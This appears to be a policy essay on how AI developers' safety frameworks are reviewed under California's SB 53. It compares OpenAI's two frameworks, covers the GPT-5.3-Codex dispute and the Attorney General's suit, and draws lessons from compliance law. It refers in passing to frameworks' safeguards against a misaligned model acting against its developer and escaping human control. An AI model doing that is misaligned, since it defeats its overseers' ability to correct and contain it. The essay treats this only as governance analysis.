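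OpenAI separated its documents on May 28, 2026, by publishing the Frontier Governance Framework. The comparison below between it and the Preparedness Framework adds to the differences already described, which concern outside experts and models used internally. It relies on critics' descriptions of the Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
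| A model at the most dangerous level | OpenAI stops further development | OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and "may" approve further development if the risk is acceptable |
| Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, is responsible | OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" and does not say who makes it |
| Loss of human control over a model | No separate assessment | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls mostly "exploratory" |
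| Keeping the document current | A review at least once a year | A yearly assessment, and published reasons within 30 days of a material change |

The first two rows support Not For Private Gain's complaint that OpenAI watered down its commitments, but the other two do not. OpenAI also commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to documenting why it accepts a model's risks and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, which a process reviewer could check.

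Two of the firmest commitments in OpenAI's newer document closely follow legal texts. One is to publish reasons for changes, which SB 53 requires, and the other is to state the conditions that would undermine a justification, which the European code of practice requires. OpenAI was specific where lawmakers or regulators had asked for specifics. A regulator that wants numerical thresholds could therefore require them directly, but it would need to know enough to specify the thresholds, or at least their form.

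In announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) explained that it would apply the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to particular legal duties, and that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach. OpenAI may also have wanted one document for two jurisdictions. In August 2025, it had urged California to treat developers that signed the European code as compliant with state requirements (OpenAI, 2025).

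The new framework came less than four months after OpenAI was publicly accused of breaking the older one. The timing is consistent with OpenAI limiting its legal exposure but does not prove it, because OpenAI had asked for a common route to compliance six months before the accusation, and Anthropic had separated its documents without a similar dispute.

Whatever the motive, the separation between the two documents matters when a voluntary promise is not kept. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had planned to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, because the document did not yet specify safeguards for such models. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, critical for cyber capabilities without making the update, although it had announced in August that it would. California would struggle to penalise this under SB 53. It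 could point out that OpenAI describes the two documents as "together" setting out its practices, but OpenAI would answer that it has expressly named the newer one as its framework under the act.

Separate documents also weaken the case for process review. Suppose a specific voluntary policy brings the developer $800,000 of the $1 million benefit, with no risk of official sanction. Moving the numbers into the legal framework would gain it only $200,000 more, which would be worthwhile only if reviewers sanctioned fewer than about one in nine misses. With the rates of 5% and 80%, the developer that was careful in three-quarters of its misses would still keep its numbers out of the legal document.

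### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability, according to the safety report released with it, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release had broken SB 53.

OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework, so the argument was about the wording of the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025). That framework calls for safeguards to prevent a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, from escaping human control and doing severe harm. The Midas Project argued that High cyber capability triggered this requirement, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

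OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had tried to clarify in the safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It had no definitive test, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

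Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan, or updated the plan before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

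One early outside reading gives each side some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed High cyber capability as a trigger for safeguards against misalignment, but only for large-scale use inside the company, and added "probably". This is closer to the Midas Project's reading than to OpenAI's, but the "probably" suggests that the text was unclear to a careful reader who was not attacking or defending a release. If the duty concerned only internal use, the public release would also have been the wrong event to examine.

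### Official action since February

The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action about GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

In a separate matter, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and other security incidents. The Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

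On November 16 Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued OpenAI. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

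Some of the statements Bonta calls misleading in the suit were quite general, such as assurances that OpenAI had appropriate safeguards. If broad assurances can lead to a suit like this one, vague wording is riskier than in the invented figures. If the yearly chance of a miss under the vague promise were 12% instead of 2%, the cost of being specific would fall to $800,000, and the developer would choose specific wording even if reviewers penalized every miss.

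But the suit also shows that leniency under SB 53 might give developers little protection. If a developer broke a specific promise for good reasons and the state excused it under that act, the same promise could still be evidence in a suit for deception. Lawmakers who wanted to protect developers that depart carefully from their promises would have to change more than one law.

### What each kind of review would have examined

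A reviewer checking whether OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex would start with the framework's text, deciding whether High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards and whether the duty applied to public releases or internal use. They would then establish what OpenAI did. If High capability was enough, as the Midas Project argues, and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke its framework, however carefully it decided. If long-range autonomy was also necessary to trigger them, as OpenAI argues, the reviewer must still find out whether the model had it, although OpenAI could not measure this directly.

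The framework's text would matter much less in a substantive review. The reviewer would ask how much damage the model could do if it acted against instructions, how well the substitute tests predicted its autonomy, and how much the extra safeguards would have reduced the danger. They might conclude that the release was safe enough even though the developer had breached its framework, or too dangerous even though the developer had fully complied.

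A process reviewer would ask when OpenAI adopted the interpretation of its framework that it later defended. The interpretation appeared in the safety report for the release, before the Midas Project made its accusation, so OpenAI did not invent it in response. But no public document shows whether OpenAI intended this interpretation when it wrote the framework in 2025 or settled on it after learning that the new model would count as High. Past practice doesn't settle this, because OpenAI had not treated any earlier launch as High in cybersecurity.

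Drafts of the framework and minutes of the Safety Advisory Group could settle the matter. The accusation would look much weaker if the group had discussed the autonomy condition months before the model existed. If the condition first appeared in a message written the week before the launch, a reviewer should suspect that the framework was interpreted to permit the launch. The reviewer would also want to know whether anybody had objected and whether the group had considered amending the framework.

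The reviewer should also ask how the group dealt with uncertainty about autonomy. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. If it had taken the same approach to long-range autonomy in February, it might have had to apply the safeguards. There may have been a good reason to treat the question differently, but a process reviewer would expect to find that reason in the record.

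If the record was good, process review would probably excuse OpenAI without deciding which reading was correct. This is a problem for the argument that process review would lead to more specific frameworks, because a developer that can choose between two readings at each release, and defend its choice with good records, gains from leaving the wording ambiguous. OpenAI called its wording ambiguous in February, but according to Not For Private Gain it had not updated the framework by September.

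Reviewers could respond by excusing a developer's first reasonable reading of an unclear clause only if the developer published a clearer version within 30 days. After that, they could read any remaining ambiguity against the developer, as courts often read ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them. A court may be reluctant to penalize someone over an unclear text, but withholding a presumption of good judgment is milder than a penalty.

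### Whether vagueness would move into the process

Even if developers wrote clear thresholds, they could be vague about how they apply them. In its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, OpenAI says that it sets performance levels in advance to indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold. It does not publish those levels, and it says the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the developer in the invented case had included such a clause next to its 50% threshold, it could have released, without the extra safeguards, a model that scored 58% and argued that, all things considered, the model had not reached the dangerous level.

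OpenAI has a respectable reason for leaving room for judgment, because a test can understate a model's ability and a committee that had to follow the score would have to ignore evidence of this. But this mainly justifies judgment that makes the rule stricter. A developer could promise to add safeguards whenever the score exceeded 50% or other evidence suggested that the test had missed something. Its committee could then use judgment to add safeguards but never to remove them. The drawback is that a test that overstated a model's ability would sometimes force the developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

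A second accusation by the Midas Project shows how loose wording about process makes a breach harder to prove. In September 2026, the group alleged that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers described in OpenAI's new framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned these major releases a tier in any of the framework's four risk categories. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

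The accusation is harder to sustain given the framework's wording. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments, but it does not clearly promise to publish a tier for every model. It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four categories. However, it does say, without the "where appropriate and practicable" qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. A reviewer with access to the files could check whether anyone did this for Astra, but the public cannot.

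Developers could be much more precise about process than they are. In the December 2025 scores, the median company earned 20% for governance. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have earned 75%, the highest such figure for any part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still developing. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Developers could name the official who can stop a release, and promise that this official will see the full test results, without waiting for better science.

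Vague process wording matters more when developers set the standard than when the law does. Under SB 53, developers write their own procedures, and a commitment to use "holistic judgment" is nearly impossible to breach. If the law required developers to record their decisions, answer objections and disclose conflicts of interest, the same phrase would protect them much less. A reviewer could ask who made the judgment, what evidence they had, and whether the performance levels were set before the test.

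Legislators would have to write the basic procedural requirements themselves. If they let developers write them and promised leniency to any developer that followed its own procedure, developers' lawyers who had agreed to a number in one clause would have a strong incentive to make the next clause as loose as possible.

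## Whether process review would reduce frameworks to paperwork

Even if legislators wrote the procedural requirements themselves, a developer might satisfy them by producing documents and changing nothing else. A reviewer sees the file but not the committee's thinking. Producing a file that looks careful takes less effort than deciding carefully, and reviewers may be unable to tell the difference. The objection is that if good records earn lenient treatment, developers will produce them without making more careful decisions.

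In the hypothetical release, such a record would be easy to produce. A lawyer could put the 6-point margin of error in an appendix that no committee member reads. Once the members had privately settled on a launch date, an assistant could write the two engineers a polite one-page reply, and a consultant could sign a letter calling the release reasonable. The committee would release the same model at 46% without the extra safeguards, and the state would now have to presume that the committee had used good judgment.

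### Window-dressing

Cosmetic compliance means procedures that satisfy a reviewer without changing what the organisation does. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, a 2003 paper by the legal scholar Krawiec, criticised American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Judges can take a convicted company's programme into account at sentencing. An employer also has a defence when a supervisor harasses an employee without its knowledge, if it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. Some lower courts treated the existence of a policy and a complaint procedure as proof of reasonable care.

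Krawiec argued that the signs of an effective programme are "easily mimicked" and that courts and regulators struggle to judge whether a programme works. A company that profits from breaking the law can adopt them to reduce its liability. Honest companies are also worse off, because they have to pay for the same structures in case an employee does something wrong. She didn't think most managers were cynical, but the law gave both kinds of company the same reason to spend money on appearances.

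She found only three large studies of the sort of programme that federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and the programmes did not deter illegal conduct in any of them. In one, Marie McKendall and her colleagues compared companies' programmes with their workplace safety violations. The recommended features did not reduce violations, and companies with more of these features had more wilful and repeated violations. McKendall's team suspected that some managers were using the programmes as cover. But companies may also have added procedures because inspectors had already caught them, and a correlation can't rule that out.

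Reviewing a procedure can also make it worse. After courts admitted managers' remarks from diversity training as evidence of discrimination, lawyers advised employers to avoid frank discussion of stereotypes and to prepare "jury worthy" sessions. A release committee could similarly sanitise its minutes.

### How judges came to trust procedures

Employers had adopted grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies as signs that they obeyed the law. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how judges treated these procedures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of the procedures that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman and colleagues call this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates shape what judges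 consider compliance.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study how this affected employees. Trained law students had coded each opinion for 45 kinds of procedure. They recorded deference only if the judge relied on a procedure without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. District court judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

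In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), for example, a woman said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy directed complaints first to that supervisor and included no promise of protection from retaliation. The judge acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do". The court in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) examined the employer's rule more closely. The employer claimed that it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against nepotism. The court ruled for her after finding that the employer had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that her promotion would not have broken it anyway.

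Employees did much worse when judges deferred to employers' procedures. Krieger and colleagues estimate that each procedure a judge accepted without scrutiny cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. A procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%, so an unexamined procedure helped the employer almost as much. Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the procedures afterwards. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

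Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. A review of a safety decision would usually meet both conditions, because the people a release endangers would have no part in the review and nobody can observe whether a committee took an objection seriously.

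### Bankers' letters after Van Gorkom

The Trans Union directors lost because they had approved a sale on too little information. Boards responded by buying fairness opinions, which are letters from an investment bank or other adviser stating that a price is fair to shareholders from a financial point of view. The court had said that an outside valuation was not essential, but Shaffer (2019), in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, describes the letters as effectively mandatory ever since for the board of a company that someone wants to buy. Between 1994 and 2003, 80% of such target companies and 37% of acquirers obtained one, according to Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*

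Critics say the banks have conflicts of interest and approve whatever price the parties have agreed. The law review article *Fairness Opinions* concludes that the letters have "little meaning", partly for this reason and partly because the valuations behind them are so subjective.

Shaffer tested whether those valuations contain information, using takeovers of public companies from 2006 to 2016. An acquired company's stock stops trading, so he usually could not check whether the bank had been right. But a few deals collapsed unexpectedly after the bank had disclosed its valuation, mostly because of regulators. The companies that banks had valued more highly later earned higher returns, even after he allowed for the premium their shareholders had lost. The valuations apparently contained information that the stock price did not reflect.

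He also found that banks fitted their analysis to the deal. Banks value a company by estimating its future cash flows and reducing them by a discount rate, so a higher rate gives a lower value. When the agreed premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks raised the discount rate by an average of 0.1 points, which reduced the valuation by about 1.5 points. That was roughly 30% of the reduction needed to fully justify the lower price.

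The evidence that fairness opinions improve decisions is weaker. Kisgen and colleagues found that the opinions had no effect on deals when the target obtained them. Acquirers with an opinion paid lower premiums, but their stock returns when they announced the deal were 2.3% lower. Investors may have suspected that the directors wanted protection for a doubtful purchase. Directors may also seek opinions mainly for doubtful purchases, in which case the opinions did not cause the lower returns. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to correct for such differences and found that the opinions did not harm shareholders' wealth. Lobe and Schenk, in *Fairness Opinions and Capital Markets*, found that the opinions created value for shareholders in Switzerland, while investors in Germany and Austria, where the legal rules differ, attached no importance to them.

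Shaffer found that banks adjusted their discount rates less in later years, which should encourage supporters of process review. He thinks the likely reason is that Delaware's Court of Chancery had criticised Goldman Sachs for valuations made to fit a deal. Boards kept buying the letters, but the letters seem to have improved after a judge read the calculations.

### A law that requires only procedure

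The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents argued that the agency needed a complete plan to protect the local mule deer. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, writing that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The agency had to discuss how to reduce the harm to the deer, but it did not have to reduce it, and it could lawfully have approved the resort while expecting to lose the whole herd.

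The Supreme Court made judicial review of environmental statements more lenient in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The railway's environmental statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court faulted it for too little analysis of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent and told judges to defer substantially to agencies about which effects to study and in how much detail. It added that a flawed statement need not undo an approval unless the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

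The act does produce long documents. The White House Council on Environmental Quality calculated that full statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, and that a typical final version ran to hundreds of pages. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and a usual limit of 150 pages. Some of the delay comes from projects waiting for money and other permits, and agencies write full statements for fewer than 1% of the decisions the act covers. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that there was little information on the costs and benefits of these reviews.

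Researchers have found that the National Environmental Policy Act has some effect on projects. The political scientist Serge Taylor argued in a 1984 book on the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers that the act gave environmental specialists inside the agencies more influence, because managers needed their help to withstand outside criticism and lawsuits. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen observed in 2002 that agencies often make a project less harmful to avoid writing a full environmental impact statement. These changes may be real, but agencies seldom check afterwards whether the promised measures worked.

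Paul Culhane and his colleagues did such a check in the 1980s, comparing 239 forecasts from 29 statements with what had happened. Few were plainly wrong, but often only because they were so vague. Agencies had the same reason as developers to avoid claims that someone could later prove false, although the act required only an informed decision.

Nobody built the Methow Valley resort, even though the Forest Service won its case. A dispute about procedure can last until a project's investors withdraw, ending the project whether it was good or bad.

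### Planning laws that reduced pollution

The best evidence that required planning can change conduct comes from factories. During the 1990s, 14 states had laws that required plants to study how they used toxic chemicals and write plans for using or releasing less. In Massachusetts, a state-certified planner had to approve each plan, but the plant did not have to carry it out. Like SB 53, these laws let companies decide what to write, but they were weaker in one respect, because SB 53 requires a frontier developer to follow its framework.

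In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear used federal reports from about 31,000 plants to compare those in these states with those elsewhere. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, and they were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Bennear could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

The plants reported their own releases, and a plant that fell below the reporting threshold could stop reporting, so some of the reported reduction may not have happened. States that passed such laws may also have differed from other states in ways the study could not account for. Even so, this is a larger effect on conduct than anyone has shown for ethics codes or bankers' letters.

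Managers may have found the cheap improvements in the first few plans and then run out of them, which would mean the laws had worked. Or they may have begun copying the previous plan, which would mean planning had become a formality. The same uncertainty would arise if AI developers' decision records led to fewer changes over time.

### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have tested whether people decide better when they must justify how they decided. In an experiment published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw asked business students to divide an advertising budget between two products after an earlier investment had gone badly. Students who expected someone to evaluate their decision process put less new money into the failing product than students who expected someone to evaluate the result.

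In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under particular conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and the process more than about any particular result. People who know the audience's views tend to say what it wants to hear, and those who have already committed themselves mostly look for arguments in their own defence.

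The hypothetical committee would fail the timing test if it chose a launch date first and wrote its reasons afterward. A detailed public checklist could also reduce the framework to paperwork, because staff would know exactly which sentences a reviewer hoped to find.

Later experiments, reported in 2011 by Bart de Langhe and colleagues, found that holding people accountable for their process improved their judgments more than holding them accountable for outcomes, but only in simple tasks, where each piece of evidence counted separately. The advantage disappeared in tasks where the meaning of one piece depended on another. Judging an AI model is often more like the second kind of task. Hacking ability, for instance, is more dangerous in a model that can also work alone for long periods.

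A 2017 paper by Welton Chang and colleagues reported results from a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. Holding forecasters accountable for both improved accuracy compared with accountability for reasoning alone. However, forecasters learn from frequent results, and a committee guarding against rare disasters does not get those.

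The committee could still make predictions that others can check. If it released the model because it expected a longer test to confirm a score below 50%, the result would arrive within weeks and show whether it was right. The accuracy of such predictions would give the reviewer some evidence of how well the committee reasons, which a well-written file can't provide.

### Where procedure changed conduct

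Measurable results seem to matter. A plant manager had to report how many pounds of each chemical the plant released, and neighbours could look up the figure, whereas a company with an ethics code reported nothing comparable. Krieger and colleagues describe a similar difference in employment, where hiring and promotion goals for which the government held companies accountable increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little.

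But published figures can't be the whole explanation for Bennear's result. Plants not subject to planning laws reported their releases to the same federal database and improved less, so planning had some effect beyond that of disclosure. It is unknown whether planning would have worked without disclosure, because every plant in the study that planned also reported.

Reviewers also have to read the documents' contents. The employer in *McDowell* lost because judges compared its rule with its conduct, and the banks seem to have changed their valuations after a judge examined some. Analysis should also begin early, because once decision-makers favor an option, the easiest use of an analysis is to defend it. Bankers usually value a company when the parties have nearly agreed on a price, and many agencies study a project that their managers already want.

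A less welcome difference is that pollution plans often served the company's own interests. A factory that wastes less solvent also buys less of it, so the law made managers look for savings. Some AI safety work also serves the developer's interests, such as closing a security hole that would expose its own secrets, but safeguards that delay a profitable launch do not. Process review will probably help most where the developer is careless and least where it understands the risk and wants to take it anyway.

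### Independent reviewers

Having outsiders examine the decision may not be enough. The bankers were outsiders too, but the board chose and paid them, and mostly wanted the deal to go ahead. Evidence from Australia is more encouraging. *The Role of Independent Expert Reports in Australian M&A Market* covers 2,888 transactions between 1991 and 2013 and finds that buyers raised the premium by 5% when an expert called an offer "neither fair nor reasonable". The effect was smaller for target companies in a weak bargaining position.

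The reports helped shareholders who could demand more money. Members of the public have no bargaining power when a developer plans a release, so a critical report would need an official who can act on it. The state could also choose the reviewer and pay the fee from a levy on developers, which would remove the reviewer's reason to please the developer. But the reviewer would know less about the developer's systems, and more outsiders would have access to its secrets. Rotating reviewers would make their views harder to predict, which Lerner and Tetlock's findings support, but each new reviewer would have to learn the systems again.

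### Earlier records

A record made before the outcome keeps a developer from inventing reasons after a disaster, but the committee can still fill that record with reasons invented to justify a choice it has already made. The banks adjusted their valuations to fit the price, even though they wrote them before anyone knew how the merger would turn out.

The developer should therefore write down the important choices before it sees the test result. It could record how many tasks the test will include, how much help the model will get, and what the committee will do if the margin of error crosses the threshold. An outsider could hold a dated copy. In the invented case, a sentence written a month earlier, such as "If the range includes 50%, we will run a longer test," would be harder to explain away than any number of meeting minutes.

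This would cost little money, but staff would lose some flexibility. They often discover during a test that they designed it badly, and they would have to justify every change. Reviewers should expect some changes and mainly check whether they all made release easier.

### Sampling decisions that ended well

Sampling lets a regulator find careless decisions that luck has hidden. It also gives developers a reason to be careful, but only if reviewers can recognise an imitation. Suppose a careful decision costs $500,000 more than a convincing file, and the penalty for faking one is $1 million. (The first figure is invented, and the second is SB 53's maximum for one violation.)

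| How the state reviews | Share of decisions reviewed | Share of imitations detected | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file only | 10% | 20% | $20,000 |
| Reads the file only | 100% | 20% | $200,000 |
| Interviews staff and repeats tests | 10% | 80% | $80,000 |
| Interviews staff and repeats tests | 70% | 80% | $560,000 |

The last row is the only one in which imitating a real process costs more than carrying one out. Reading every file would not be enough, and neither would a thorough review of one decision in ten, unless the penalty rose above $6.25 million.

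Thorough reviews are expensive and take time from the engineers who do the safety work. However, frontier developers make few major releases a year, so a state could examine most of them and use sampling only for smaller internal decisions. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff judged that a test could continue despite an alert. If the test had ended without incident, nobody outside the company would normally have reviewed that decision.

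### A minimum substantive floor

None of these remedies stops a committee that has considered the evidence honestly and still wants to take too much risk. To stop it, the law needs a limit that applies however good the committee's records are. The Endangered Species Act sets one by forbidding federal agencies to take actions likely to jeopardise a protected species. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam because it threatened a small fish called the snail darter, and no explanation from the builders could justify continuing. The environmental policy act has no such limit, so the Forest Service could lawfully have accepted the loss of every mule deer in the Methow Valley.

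The episode also shows the political cost of a strict limit. Congress exempted the dam the following year, and its builders finished it.

For AI, a floor might require extra safeguards before release whenever a score's margin of error crossed the threshold, however well the committee had documented its reasons. But if developers still chose their own thresholds, the developer in the invented case could raise its threshold from 50% to 60% and pass. Legislators or a regulator would therefore have to set or approve the threshold, and replace it as tests became outdated. They would hold back some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. Developers might also come to treat the floor as all that anyone could expect of them.

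A fixed threshold would also tempt companies to manipulate the measurement. Banks that wanted to justify a price could change the discount rate by a tenth of a point. Similarly, a developer that needed a lower score could give the model fewer attempts at each task or less time to finish it. A regulator that set a fixed threshold would therefore still need reviewers who understood the test well enough to repeat it.
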